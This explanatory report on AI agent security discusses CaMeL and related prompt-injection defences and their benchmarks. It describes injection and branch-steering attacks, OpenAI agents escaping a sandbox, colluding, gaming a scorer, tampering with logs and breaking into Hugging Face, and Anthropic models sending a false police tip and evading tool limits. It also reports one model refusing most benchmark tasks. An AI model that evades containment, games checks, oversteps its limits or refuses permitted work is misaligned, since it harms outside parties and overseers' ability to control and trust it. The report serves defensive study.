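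The benchmark has 97 user tasks and 35 attack goals, divided among office work, banking, travel and the messaging service Slack. Combining every task with every goal in the same area gives the number of security tests:

(40 × 14) + (16 × 9) + (20 × 7) + (21 × 5) = 949

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, October 2026) reports a re-run with newer models. The team, which includes one of CaMeL's designers, adapted AgentDojo so that a coordinating agent delegates work to two to four specialised agents, each with its own CaMeL protection. Without CaMeL, this version was about as difficult for models as the original. The team set no data policies, so the results show what the fixed plans achieve without them.

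| Model | Tasks completed without CaMeL | Tasks completed with CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 84.4% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 2.1% | 0.0% |

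Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 tasks, perhaps because it associated the benchmark with attacks, so its task figures cover only the other 45. CaMeL reduced the number it completed from 41 to 38, a difference that could be chance. GPT-5.5 completed 71 of the 97 tasks with CaMeL, down from 84 without it. The older and smaller models completed about half as many tasks with CaMeL as without it. Averaged over the five models, the attack success rate fell from 12.9% to 0.2%. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) says CaMeL stops nearly all AgentDojo attacks while keeping task performance comparable. The re-run supports the claim about attacks, but it supports the claim about task performance only for the strongest models.

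GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in this test without CaMeL, so adding CaMeL prevented no attacks, and the model completed 13 fewer tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that such a model is safe. AgentDojo's attacks are fixed texts, and a model that resists them may still fail against attackers who adapt, like those in the competition Dziemian and colleagues reported.

CaMeL's advantage is clearer against attacks that adapt. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write hidden instructions, told it which ones had worked and had it try again, for six rounds. Against PIGuard, a filter that looks for injected instructions, fixed attacks never succeeded on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, but adaptive ones succeeded 28% of the time. CaMeL was the most effective of the ten defences overall because it doesn't have to recognise attacks, so rewording them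 gains little. But it also reduced task completion the most on four of the five models.

The few attacks that got past CaMeL in the October re-run all exploited the handover between agents. In an example from Peters-Gill and colleagues, a user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to Julie over Slack. Hidden text in the applicant database contained an instruction to send a copy to an outside address. The coordinating agent's privileged model never read that text, but its plan pasted the summary into an instruction for the agent that sends messages. The second agent treated the whole instruction as its user's request and added an extra email to its plan. The team's fix passes such material through a separate channel that the second agent's privileged model cannot read. With this fix, no attack succeeded, but GPT-5.5's completion rate fell further, to 66%.

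The interpreter's labels can also miss indirect influence, which is a known gap. For example, a plan might address a report to the whole team, then change the recipient to the manager if an email is marked confidential. If the email isn't marked, the report goes to the whole team. The email's content determined the recipient, but the recipient may still be labeled "trusted". The interpreter is part of the trusted computing base, so a mistake like this can undermine the guarantee.

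CaMeL also makes agents much slower. *AttriGuard* (2026) reports that, in tests with Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, AgentDojo tasks took ten to a hundred times as long with CaMeL as with an unprotected agent. The paper proposes a rival defence, so its authors had a reason to emphasise CaMeL's drawbacks, and delays will vary with the model and the implementation. The delay might not matter when an agent files invoices overnight, but users would probably mind waiting minutes for an answer about today's calendar.

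### Short tasks and predictable plans

Xiang and colleagues argue that AgentDojo makes systems like CaMeL look better than they are. A fixed plan works only if the privileged model can predict the necessary steps from the request, and AgentDojo rarely tests cases where it can't. They cite *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026), which found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan along the way. Paying a named bill, for instance, doesn't, because the agent only has to read the file and send the money. The average task takes about three and a half steps.

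Fixed plans cause some trouble even on these tasks. GPT-5.5 completed 13 fewer tasks with CaMeL, more than twice the number that Li and colleagues counted as needing a new plan. Peters-Gill and colleagues attribute most of the failures in their tests to committing to a plan before seeing any data. The privileged model has to write code for a file it has never seen, so it can't look at a badly formatted file and adjust, as a person could.

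Li and colleagues built a harder benchmark of 60 tasks in shopping, software management and daily life, averaging about seven steps. Every task requires replanning and includes a helpful instruction from a third party, such as a shop's request to log in before paying. CaMeL completed none of the tasks with any of the four models in the main comparison, and no attack on it succeeded. An unprotected GPT-4o agent completed 53% of the tasks, and 38% of attacks on it succeeded.

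CaMeL scored zero, as an agent that was switched off would have. But the benchmark contains only tasks that a fixed plan cannot handle, so its design almost guarantees that score. The benchmark doesn't measure how much real office work consists of such tasks. Li and colleagues also instructed the agents not to ask for confirmation, which rules out one of the ways CaMeL can deal with a doubtful step.

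The same tests included DRIFT, a defence that starts with a plan but lets a model approve changes to it. With GPT-4o, DRIFT completed 30% of the tasks and let through 0.8% of the attacks. Letting the plan change recovered over half of the unprotected agent's performance, but attackers can try to get the model to approve harmful changes. When Ma and colleagues attacked DRIFT with adaptive instructions on GPT-4o-mini, the attack success rate on AgentDojo rose from 2.6% to 6.4%.

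AgentDojo has other faults, and not all of them favour CaMeL. Its attacks usually have goals far from what the user asked for, whereas Xiang and colleagues point out that a real attacker might simply change a $100 payment to $1,000. On the other hand, *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a test in which the planted text overwrites the bill the agent is supposed to pay. No defence could complete that task, so it makes all of them look less useful than they are.

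### When conditions change

Xiang and colleagues describe an agent that has to fetch last week's sales from a billing service and plot them. Its plan uses an address that the service has since withdrawn, so the service returns an error. A useful agent would look up the new address and continue, but one with a fixed plan can only fail or repeat the same request. Debugging is even harder for an agent with a fixed plan, because a programmer who asks it to fix failing tests cannot know in advance what the first error will show, and each repair changes the next error.

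One answer is to write plans with many branches. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. Their privileged model wrote a branch for each situation it could foresee, such as a login page or a cookie notice. An average plan had about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for CaMeL's AgentDojo plans. The protected system kept up to 57% of the performance of an unprotected frontier model and used 1.88 times as many tokens. The 57% is based on five attempts at each task, with a success on any attempt counted. On a single attempt, the system completed 31 of the same 109 tasks, or 28%.

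This is better than one might expect from a plan written without seeing the screen, and it suggests that much computer work is fairly predictable. But branches in a plan create a risk, because an attacker who cannot add a step may still be able to choose which existing step the agent takes. Foerster and colleagues put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The plan included a step for dismissing cookie notices, so the agent clicked on the advertisement and went to the attacker's site. Xiang and colleagues raise the same concern and add that nobody can list every error in advance.

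Fixed policies have a similar weakness. CaMeL's rule for payments on AgentDojo requires, roughly, that the recipient's details come from the user alone. If a user asks the agent to pay a bill that arrived by email, the rule blocks the legitimate payment because the account number comes from the bill. The rule also doesn't restrict the amount. If a user asks the agent to pay Joe back for a bunch of flowers and the agent looks up the price on the web, an attacker could inflate the payment by planting a false price.

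### NVIDIA's six-part architecture

Xiang and colleagues conclude that a general-purpose agent must be able to revise both its plan and its policy as it works. Their architecture has six parts. The table shows how they apply to the billing example.

| Part | Function | In the billing example |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | Writes the plan and policy, and proposes changes | Proposes using the service's new address |
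| Plan and policy approver | Reviews proposals, and can refer them to a person | Judges whether the new address serves the request |
| Plan | Sets out how to do the task | Fetch last week's sales, then draw the chart |
| Executor | Turns the next step into a specific tool call | Requests the invoices |
| Policy | Sets out what the agent may do | Read from the billing service and nowhere else |
| Policy enforcer | Allows or blocks each call | Blocks a request to any other server |

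After each call, the executor reports the result or the refusal to the orchestrator, which can then propose a new plan. The researchers describe CaMeL as a version of this architecture without the feedback. Adding the feedback makes the agent more useful but lets outside text influence the plan, which CaMeL was designed to prevent. A person or a system then has to distinguish innocent changes to the plan from malicious ones.

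Fixed rules can do part of this. For example, a rule can stop an agent from writing files outside its own folder, whatever the reason. But a rule cannot easily determine whether an unfamiliar address belongs to the billing service's new version or is a new and risky source of data. Xiang and colleagues would let a language model make that judgement under tight restrictions. The model would receive a structured record of the steps so far and the proposed change, but not the web page or error message that prompted the change. Its only task would be to decide whether the change is justified, so an attacker would have no other task to redirect.

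They suggest using models to write checks as well. If a user wants a company's fourth-quarter revenue, a model could write a short program that accepts only a number from the right cell of the right table. Ordinary software would then apply the check, so instructions hidden elsewhere on the page would have no effect.

Xiang and colleagues concede that this gives up CaMeL's firm guarantee. They aim to defeat simple attacks and make the rest harder to carry out, much as a careful human assistant ignores obvious scams but might fall for an elaborate one. This seems a reasonable aim for a general-purpose agent, but the paper presents no tests of the full architecture. An attacker can also influence a structured summary. If a malicious page supplies a plausible but false address, the proposed change will contain that address, and the approver may have little other information to check it against.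 The design also needs a policy that changes correctly with the task, which *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists as one of three unsolved problems.

### Requests that only the user can settle

Even a perfect model couldn't reliably make some decisions, because the request doesn't contain enough information. Xiang and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a summary of all "urgent" emails, which might mean those with a deadline in the next day or those with a particular label. In a more dangerous case, a developer asks an agent to investigate a bug report that recommends downloading and running a script to reproduce the fault. The developer may want the agent to run the script, but it could be an attack. Only the developer or their employer can decide whether that risk is acceptable.

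Vague requests are also easier to attack. Ma and colleagues grouped AgentDojo's tasks by how much of each task is left for outside material to determine. Against an undefended GPT-4o-mini agent, the fixed attacks succeeded 87.5% of the time when the user left the choice of action to something the agent would read, for example by asking it to do everything on an online to-do list. The rates were 63.9% and 43.3% for the two groups of more specific tasks.

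An agent that stopped to ask about every doubtful step would save its user little work, and Willison warns that people who face constant requests for approval start agreeing to everything. Xiang and colleagues suggest asking most questions at the start and learning the user's preferences over time. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) describes a system that asks at the start. Before fixing its plan, it asks the user for any security-critical value that the plan depends on and that neither the user nor an authorised source has supplied. In the calendar example, it could ask for the list of attendees before opening Priya's email. Hidden text could not then add Mallory, but the user would have to type the names that the agent was supposed to find.

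### Which agents CaMeL can protect today

CaMeL suits agents whose steps follow from the request and whose tools have clear, separate functions. Such an agent could schedule meetings among colleagues, pay regular suppliers from a stored list or send a weekly report to fixed recipients. The organisation has to describe in advance what each tool returns, because the plan has to specify how to handle the output before any model has seen it. Someone also has to write and update the policies.

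With a strong model, the loss on such jobs is moderate. Peters-Gill and colleagues also tested CaMeL on a set of industrial maintenance tasks, where GPT-5.5's completion rate fell from 87.5% to 82.1% and Fable 5's from 88.4% to 67.0%. The two models ranked in the opposite order on AgentDojo, so an organisation would have to measure the loss on its own work. A cheap model is a poor choice for writing plans because the weaker models lost so much. Willison notes that the quarantined model can be smaller and could run on the user's own computer, which would keep private documents away from the company that supplies the privileged model.

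Most of the lost tasks are ones the agent fails to finish, which is less serious than leaking a file. But some failures are harder to notice. In the maintenance tests, an agent that could not find data for the requested period sometimes returned data for a nearby one, and the fixed plan continued unchanged.

CaMeL only partly works for agents that operate a screen. It prevents a web page from adding new actions to their plans, but they complete far fewer tasks with it, and a fake button can still lead them down the wrong branch of the plan. Useful rules about clicks are also hard to write.

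CaMeL cannot yet protect agents that debug software, research an open question on the web or carry out whatever instructions they find in a document. In these jobs the agent must choose each step based on what it has just read, which CaMeL forbids. An organisation could divide such a job, using fixed plans for the predictable parts and having a person decide whenever the plan needs to change. It could also use a more flexible defence such as DRIFT and accept that some attacks will succeed. If a single successful attack would be intolerable and nobody has time to supervise, the organisation would have to avoid using an agent for that job for now.

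## The Hugging Face break-in by OpenAI's agents

CaMeL and similar designs protect users from strangers who plant instructions in material that an agent reads. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, involved no outside attacker. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack when hundreds of the agents escaped their closed environment and broke into the platform. According to KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, OpenAI had told the models to hack but had not told them to leave the test environment.

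There are two detailed accounts of the break-in: a technical report by OpenAI and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published on 26 August 2026. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote the METR report with a researcher from the safety group Redwood Research after six days at OpenAI's offices. The accounts agree on the main dates but differ on what the agents were trying to do.

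### From a test to a break-in

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures hacking skill. In each task, an agent must use a known flaw in a program to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves success. OpenAI ran the tests in sandboxes and switched off some of its usual safeguards, including the classifiers that block dangerous hacking, to measure the most the models could do.

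Two models took part in the break-in. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, with its safeguards on. The other was an unreleased research model, which did most of the hacking. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. The trouble had begun two months earlier, while OpenAI was still training models.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May | Agents in training runs start leaving notes for one another on a shared internal service, and some reach the internet without permission. An OpenAI team notices. |
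| 26–27 June | Agents in a hacking evaluation gain administrator control of the service. A monitoring tool raises an alert, but the staff on call advise that the run need not stop. |
| 4–6 July | Heavy agent activity brings the service down. Staff discover the break-in, take the service offline and close the routes they know about. |
| 7 July | OpenAI restarts its hacking evaluations. |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board. |
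| 10–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face, which cuts off their access on 13 July. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly discloses an intrusion. |
| 19–20 July | An alert about a separate break-in, on OpenAI's own research systems, leads OpenAI to connect its agents with the Hugging Face attack. |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role. |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model. |

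Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026) dates the hack to "between May and July". Agents used other people's Hugging Face accounts in May, but OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July attack.

By 13 July the agents had run their own code in 41 places in Hugging Face's live systems and downloaded four private code repositories. They also proposed a change to Hugging Face's source code, but the change never reached a released product. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing that OpenAI's agents were behind it. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company replaced the affected credentials, tightened its controls, hired outside forensic specialists and reported the attack to law enforcement.

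### What the agents were after

Some ExploitGym tasks are unintentionally impossible because nobody can exploit the flaw they specify. OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents with an impossible task and a lot of time looked for other ways to pass.

METR counted about 1,200 agents on the main board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. About 700 of them later joined the attack.

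Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to produce valid flags without doing the tasks. But their written reasoning shows that they expected the scoring program to read the record of their work and disqualify any agent that had obtained its flag the wrong way. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it, not to steal answers. The scorer made no such check, and as far as METR could tell, it would have accepted the flags the agents already had.

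OpenAI instead describes agents looking for solutions to their tasks. METR's explanation fits the evidence better, since many of the agents had already concluded that their tasks had no solution. The difference affects prevention because a laboratory can keep answers out of agents' reach, but if the agents are trying to find out how it checks their work, the checking system is also a target.

Agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their assignment, but over 90% of the 533 agents that had already spent several hours on the board quickly joined in. They said they joined because the research would be useful to the group and they wanted to help their "peers". At least one agent refused. A copy of the METR report on the forum LessWrong, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, quotes it describing another agent's activity as malicious.

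OpenAI traces the behaviour partly to training. It reviewed past runs and found that cheating and probing of the surrounding systems had become more common as training went on. In some cases the model had been rewarded for a result it got by going outside its permitted limits, which made similar behaviour more likely later. This is the specification gaming described earlier, on a much larger scale.

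METR's evidence has limits. Its three investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts and relied heavily on AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable", to analyse them. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes otherwise. A commenter on LessWrong objected to these terms and called for the kind of access that American transport accident investigators have. The most important limit for the argument about containment is that METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards from the investigation. METR can explain what the agents did and why, but it did not assess whether better containment would have stopped them.

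### The principles that failed

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* explains the failure in terms of three of its principles.

OpenAI did not achieve complete mediation. It blocked the agents' direct internet connections, but the shared internal service could still make connections on their behalf, so some requests avoided the check. OpenAI also failed to control information flow, since agents in separate sandboxes could leave messages for one another on the same service. The setup also violated least privilege, because the agents needed the service for one narrow purpose but could use it for much more.

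The service was a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler, because it used its own network access on behalf of agents that were not supposed to have any. As far as METR understands, the service's makers did not design it to keep different users' activity apart. OpenAI was still relying on it as part of a security boundary.

### The case that OpenAI could have contained the agents

The researchers discuss the incident in response to the objection that a sufficiently capable agent will find and exploit weaknesses in whatever confines it. They reply that the incident shows designers have to apply the principles across the whole boundary, including shared services and indirect routes, not that containment is inherently ineffective. OpenAI guarded the direct route but left an indirect one open, which is a familiar mistake in network security.

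OpenAI's timeline supports this explanation. In May, a team noticed unauthorised internet access. In June, staff linked suspicious activity to a hacking evaluation and let it continue. In July, they found that agents had taken over the service, and the evaluations were running again two days later. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand its importance. It accepts that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have led to an earlier response.

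The remedies are also mostly conventional. OpenAI has removed the shared service from the affected environment and is restricting outbound connections to a short list of approved destinations. High-risk code must now run inside virtual machines, which imitate a separate computer, behind two independent layers of network control. The company is also building tools to shut an evaluation down quickly. It says least privilege, isolation and strong authentication are as vital as ever.

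The researchers concede that building and testing such a system is difficult, particularly when containment depends on large, general-purpose services. A reference monitor must be small enough to test completely, according to the standard quoted earlier, and a big commercial product that many programs share is not. A laboratory could replace it with something much smaller, but its agents would lose some functions they use for legitimate work. Deciding which functions an agent needs is again the unsolved problem of writing the right policy.

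### The case that containment will keep failing

A critic can accept this explanation and still doubt that careful design is enough. After the July takeover, OpenAI closed the routes it knew about. A day after the evaluations restarted, agents got back onto the internet through flaws that neither OpenAI nor the software's makers had known about. Agents need only one serious flaw to get through a boundary, so designers have to find them all. Tens of thousands of agents can also search for longer, and in more places at once, than any human team.

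In *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, Schneier (2026) quotes a tester who concluded that an ordinary virtual machine is no longer enough to contain an agent with strong hacking skills. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators, speaking personally, calls the incident a major warning shot and thinks it might be the last one.

A United Nations body has given this concern its fullest official statement. The General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has 40 members, in August 2025. Its first brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, appeared on 21 September 2026 and deals with this incident. By "loss of control" it means that people can no longer count on being able to steer an autonomous AI system, keep it within limits or shut it down. In the accompanying press release, *Key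 Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, the panel's co-chair Yoshua Bengio lists three conditions that researchers had long warned could lead to it:

- a misaligned goal
- the capability to pursue it
- an environment that allows it

Bengio says that the goal, the capability and the environment were all present in a real system in the summer of 2026. The agents' goal was to pass the test by any available route. They had the capability, since hacking was the skill OpenAI had set out to measure. The environment included the shared service, the missing safeguards and the slow response.

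If loss of control needs all three conditions, removing any one should prevent it. Developers can change the environment through better containment and the goal through better training, but capability is the hardest to remove because they are working to increase it. The objection to relying on containment is most serious if training also keeps producing unintended goals, because containment is then the only protection left and has to withstand a stronger agent every few months.

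The panel accepts part of each explanation. It says the immediate lesson is that OpenAI overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. It is more concerned that current training can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly violate safety instructions and hide what they do. This makes it uncertain whether today's safeguards will work "once agents can understand them and plan around them". The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it does not find the uncertainty reassuring. Panel member Qinghua Lu recommends borrowing incident reporting, independent scrutiny and layered safeguards from aviation, medicine and cybersecurity, but warns that these may not be enough for more capable agents.

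*The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) argues that the brief treats a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery about models and neglects the established remedy of holding companies liable. The criticism is fair about responsibility, since OpenAI chose the test, the settings and the date of the restart. Liability would also give laboratories a strong reason to contain their agents, but a company can be fully responsible for an accident and still not know how to prevent the next one.

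### What evidence could settle it

Because OpenAI's containment had obvious gaps, the incident shows that agents can escape from a badly designed system but is a poor test of whether good containment works. This direct evidence favours the researchers' diagnosis but doesn't refute the objection.

Some of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's controls worked. OpenAI's network rules blocked an agent's direct attempt to reach the internet, and Hugging Face's permissions blocked several attempts to gain wider access. METR found no evidence that agents had erased the earlier parts of their own records by 13 July, although many tried. The agents' failures suggest that capable agents cannot get past every control. But the controls did not prevent the break-in, because the agents found other routes.

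OpenAI's main lesson is that each protection should have several independent layers behind it, so that an agent has to defeat all of them. A simple calculation shows why this helps, and why the message board was so damaging. Suppose there are three layers and each agent has a 1% chance of getting past any one of them. These figures are invented for illustration. An agent working alone gets past all three with a probability of 0.01³, or one in a million. If 10,000 agents try separately, the chance that at least one escapes is

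1 − (1 − 0.01³)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1%

Now suppose that the agents can share what they learn. Once any agent has defeated a layer, all of them can get past it, so each layer has to fail only once. The chance of an escape becomes

(1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰⁰)³ ≈ 100%

The two cases have the same layers and differ only in whether the agents can communicate. Isolating agents from one another is therefore as important as isolating them from the internet, and the lack of isolation between agents was one of the flaws in OpenAI's design.

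The calculation ignores human monitoring. Defeating layers one by one takes time and may set off alarms, as it did on 27 June. OpenAI let that run continue, restarted its hacking evaluations on 7 July after a brief halt, and did not block ExploitGym altogether until 20 July, 23 days after the alarm. When OpenAI understood what was happening, it could still shut the agents down. By the panel's definition, humans had failed to constrain the agents but had not lost the ability to stop them. A containment system that holds for only a few days can be good enough if someone responds to the first alarm.

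Responders also need accurate records. METR found small-scale tampering in about 7% of the transcripts it examined, meaning that the transcript did not match what the agent had done. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different records. METR says it may have missed better-hidden tampering. However, the agents discussed their attempts openly in their written reasoning, and the reasoning METR saw was about deceiving the automated scorer rather than people.

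A better test would let outside testers attack a system that applies the principles throughout, using agents at least as capable as the ones that escaped. The case for containment would be much stronger if the agents failed over many attempts, and the objection would be much stronger if they kept finding new flaws after each round of repairs. Repeating the test with each new generation of models would show whether defences or agents were improving faster. OpenAI plans to test its new environment continuously with its own models, which should find flaws, but outsiders will have little reason to trust a good result unless someone independent can check it.

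### California's claim that the attack was foreseeable

On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court under the state's law against unfair and unlawful business practices. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports the state's claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security practices. *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (CalMatters, 2026) likewise reports that the state blames a lack of safeguards.

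The suit also covers incidents other than the Hugging Face break-in. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI officials admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The state also accuses the company of deceiving the public about such incidents and of obstructing the investigation by answering subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. OpenAI responded that it is working on misaligned model behaviour and that the case targets a problem facing "every major AI lab", according to *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (The Straits Times, 2026).

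The dates in OpenAI's own report give the state's claim considerable support. By 5 July OpenAI had evidence that agents in this kind of evaluation had taken over an internal system, and it had known since May of agents reaching the internet without permission. It was reasonable to expect another escape when the tests restarted on 7 July, though perhaps nobody could have predicted that agents would attack Hugging Face in particular.

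OpenAI had grounds for a longer pause than the one it took in early July, whichever explanation of the incident is right. If better containment would have worked, OpenAI should have built it before running the tests, and if no containment could be relied on, it had a reason not to run them at all with safeguards off. The pause ended once staff had closed the known routes. A stricter condition, such as proof that no shared service could carry an agent's requests to the internet, would have kept the evaluations off until OpenAI had fixed the design.

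OpenAI's reply that every major laboratory has the same problem may be true, but it is a weak defence on foreseeability, because a problem the whole industry knows about is easier to foresee. The reply is more useful to people who doubt containment, since repeated failures at several well-funded companies would be harder to blame on one company's carelessness. But industry-wide faults could produce the same pattern, so even 80 incidents would not settle the matter without details of how each one happened.

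### What it means for ordinary companies

OpenAI employs security specialists and knows its own models better than any customer could. If it can't contain its agents, a company with a small IT department seems to have little chance. Pirch and colleagues found that even personal agents are hard to run safely.

Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who points out that email, Slack and shared documents could connect separately deployed agents at ordinary companies, as the internal service connected OpenAI's. Green fears a worm, an attack that spreads by itself from one system to the next. A message that hijacks one company's agent could make it send the same message to other agents. Giving each agent a separate sandbox would not prevent this if the agents could read each other's mail.

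In other ways, the incident is less relevant to ordinary companies than it seems. Few companies launch tens of thousands of agents, ask them to hack, give some of them impossible tasks and turn off the safeguards. OpenAI let some agents work for far longer than its products allow, and agents with more time to reason were more likely to join the message board. In follow-up experiments, OpenAI added the instructions and surrounding software from its commercial products, and the models' tendency to compromise outside systems fell more than a hundredfold. A second model that reviews risky actions in those products would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. These results are preliminary and come from OpenAI itself, and the actions the second model misses could still cause a serious failure. But the results suggest that an agent handling invoices is much less likely to behave this way.

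Companies can also limit the harm such an agent could do more easily than a laboratory that measures hacking skill, which has to give its agents powerful tools. An accounts department can give an agent access to one folder and no internet connection, and make sure that nothing else the agent can reach will connect to the internet for it. The incident is a reason to check carefully for this indirect route to the internet, since OpenAI missed it.

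A company can also be attacked by someone else's agents, as Hugging Face was. Refusing to use agents would not have protected Hugging Face. OpenAI expects criminals to copy these methods and advises other organisations to prepare for attacks by coordinated groups of agents. A general deployment pause would not have prevented the break-in either, because OpenAI was testing the agents internally and the model that did most of the hacking had never been on sale. Marcus's call for a recall, which followed later incidents, concerns agents that the public can already use.

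## The call to recall internet-connected agents

On 10 October 2026 Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, called on the United States government to recall internet-connected AI agents. The day before, Anthropic had disclosed that its models had done things on other people's websites that nobody had asked them to do. Marcus already thought OpenAI was handling incidents like the Hugging Face break-in inadequately. The similar incidents at Anthropic convinced him that the current generation of agents "simply cannot be trusted", whoever makes them.

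### What Marcus wants off the market

The recall would cover open-ended agents with internet access. Marcus doesn't define "open-ended", but it most naturally means an agent that accepts a general goal and works out its own steps, such as one that books a holiday on whatever websites it finds. A program that only sorts invoices on a closed network would stay on sale. Many products fall between the two. For example, a customer-service agent that looks up parcels on a courier's website has internet access and some choice about what to do, so its maker couldn't tell from the post whether to withdraw it.

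Marcus wants the Trump administration to temporarily recall these agents. He compares them to a car with defective brakes, which should come off the market until someone can fix it. The administration had instead asked AI companies for more disclosure, which Marcus likened to asking criminals to report their own crimes each month. Slashdot's *Claude Sent Police a Fake Murder Tip* (2026) apparently refers to the same step when it reports a mandate to disclose security incidents.

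Marcus has worried for years about AI agents having internet access. In UnHerd, he recalled warning the US Senate about AutoGPT, an early agent that could write code and go online by itself. AutoGPT was too unreliable and expensive to do much harm before people lost patience with it. Today's agents work far better, which makes his warning more relevant. Marcus (2026) argues in *Employees at OpenAI and Anthropic are panicking* that a model's power matters less than whether anyone can control it and whether it has free access to the internet.

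### What Anthropic disclosed

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts the unwanted actions into four kinds. Claude models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, reached data that required a token or a fee, and used URL shorteners to get around limits on the tool that fetches web pages. A URL shortener creates a short web address that redirects to a longer one. If a tool checks only the address the model gives it, it never checks the destination, which is a failure of complete mediation.

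The best-known case began on 18 July, when Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page, about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia, had a police tip form. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions forbade logging in, opening accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out forms. The model wrote that it "may have information regarding this case" and that it remembered a person matching the description near the street named on the page, though the page contained no description of the killer.

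The tip did little damage because its notification email went to spam and no investigator followed it up. But Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that nobody at Anthropic or the police department knew about the tip until Anthropic found it in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days later. Anthropic told the police on 7 October. In The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), the department calls the delay "unacceptable" and objects to an AI system posing as a person with information about a killing.

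In another case, an unreleased research model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, or the model closed it by mistake, the model went to the official form's website and submitted the form there. 凤凰网's *Anthropic自曝家丑* (2026), a Chinese summary of the New York Times report on the disclosure, says that Anthropic's models also sent an agency a form they were explicitly told not to submit. According to Political Wire's *AI Agents Tried to Fill Out Visa Forms* (2026), the Times also reported visa applications on the State Department's website.

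Anthropic said the cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less serious than the hacking incidents it reported earlier. It briefed the White House and notified each agency involved. It also switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, adds that the company's new tooling blocked every case in the report, but notes that Anthropic did not say how many incidents it had found, how many transcripts it had searched or how often the behaviour occurred.

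### Test failures as evidence about products

As with the Hugging Face break-in, recalling products on sale would not have prevented these cases, which arose in Anthropic's own evaluations and internal use. The research model that submitted the government form had never been on sale. This is a serious gap in Marcus's argument, but the incidents are still relevant. If a production car's brakes fail on a test track, a regulator can reasonably worry about the same model on the road.

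The comparison works better for some incidents than for others. In July Anthropic reported that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during hacking tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) explains that a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner had left the test environments connected to the internet, and the models treated real systems as part of the exercise. One model's fictional target had the same name as a real company. Anthropic had also removed the safeguards it puts on public models, which it says would have blocked the behaviour, so the incident is more like a crash in a car whose test drivers had disconnected the brakes.

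The false murder tip is milder but better evidence for a recall. Novaknown notes that Anthropic sells Claude Haiku 4.5 to businesses and developers. Safeguards against hacking would be unlikely to stop a model from filling in a public form, and a customer could easily give an agent a browser and the same incomplete instructions. A customer could also prevent the problem with a rule outside the model that holds every form submission until a person approves it.

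### Mitchell and colleagues: limiting autonomy

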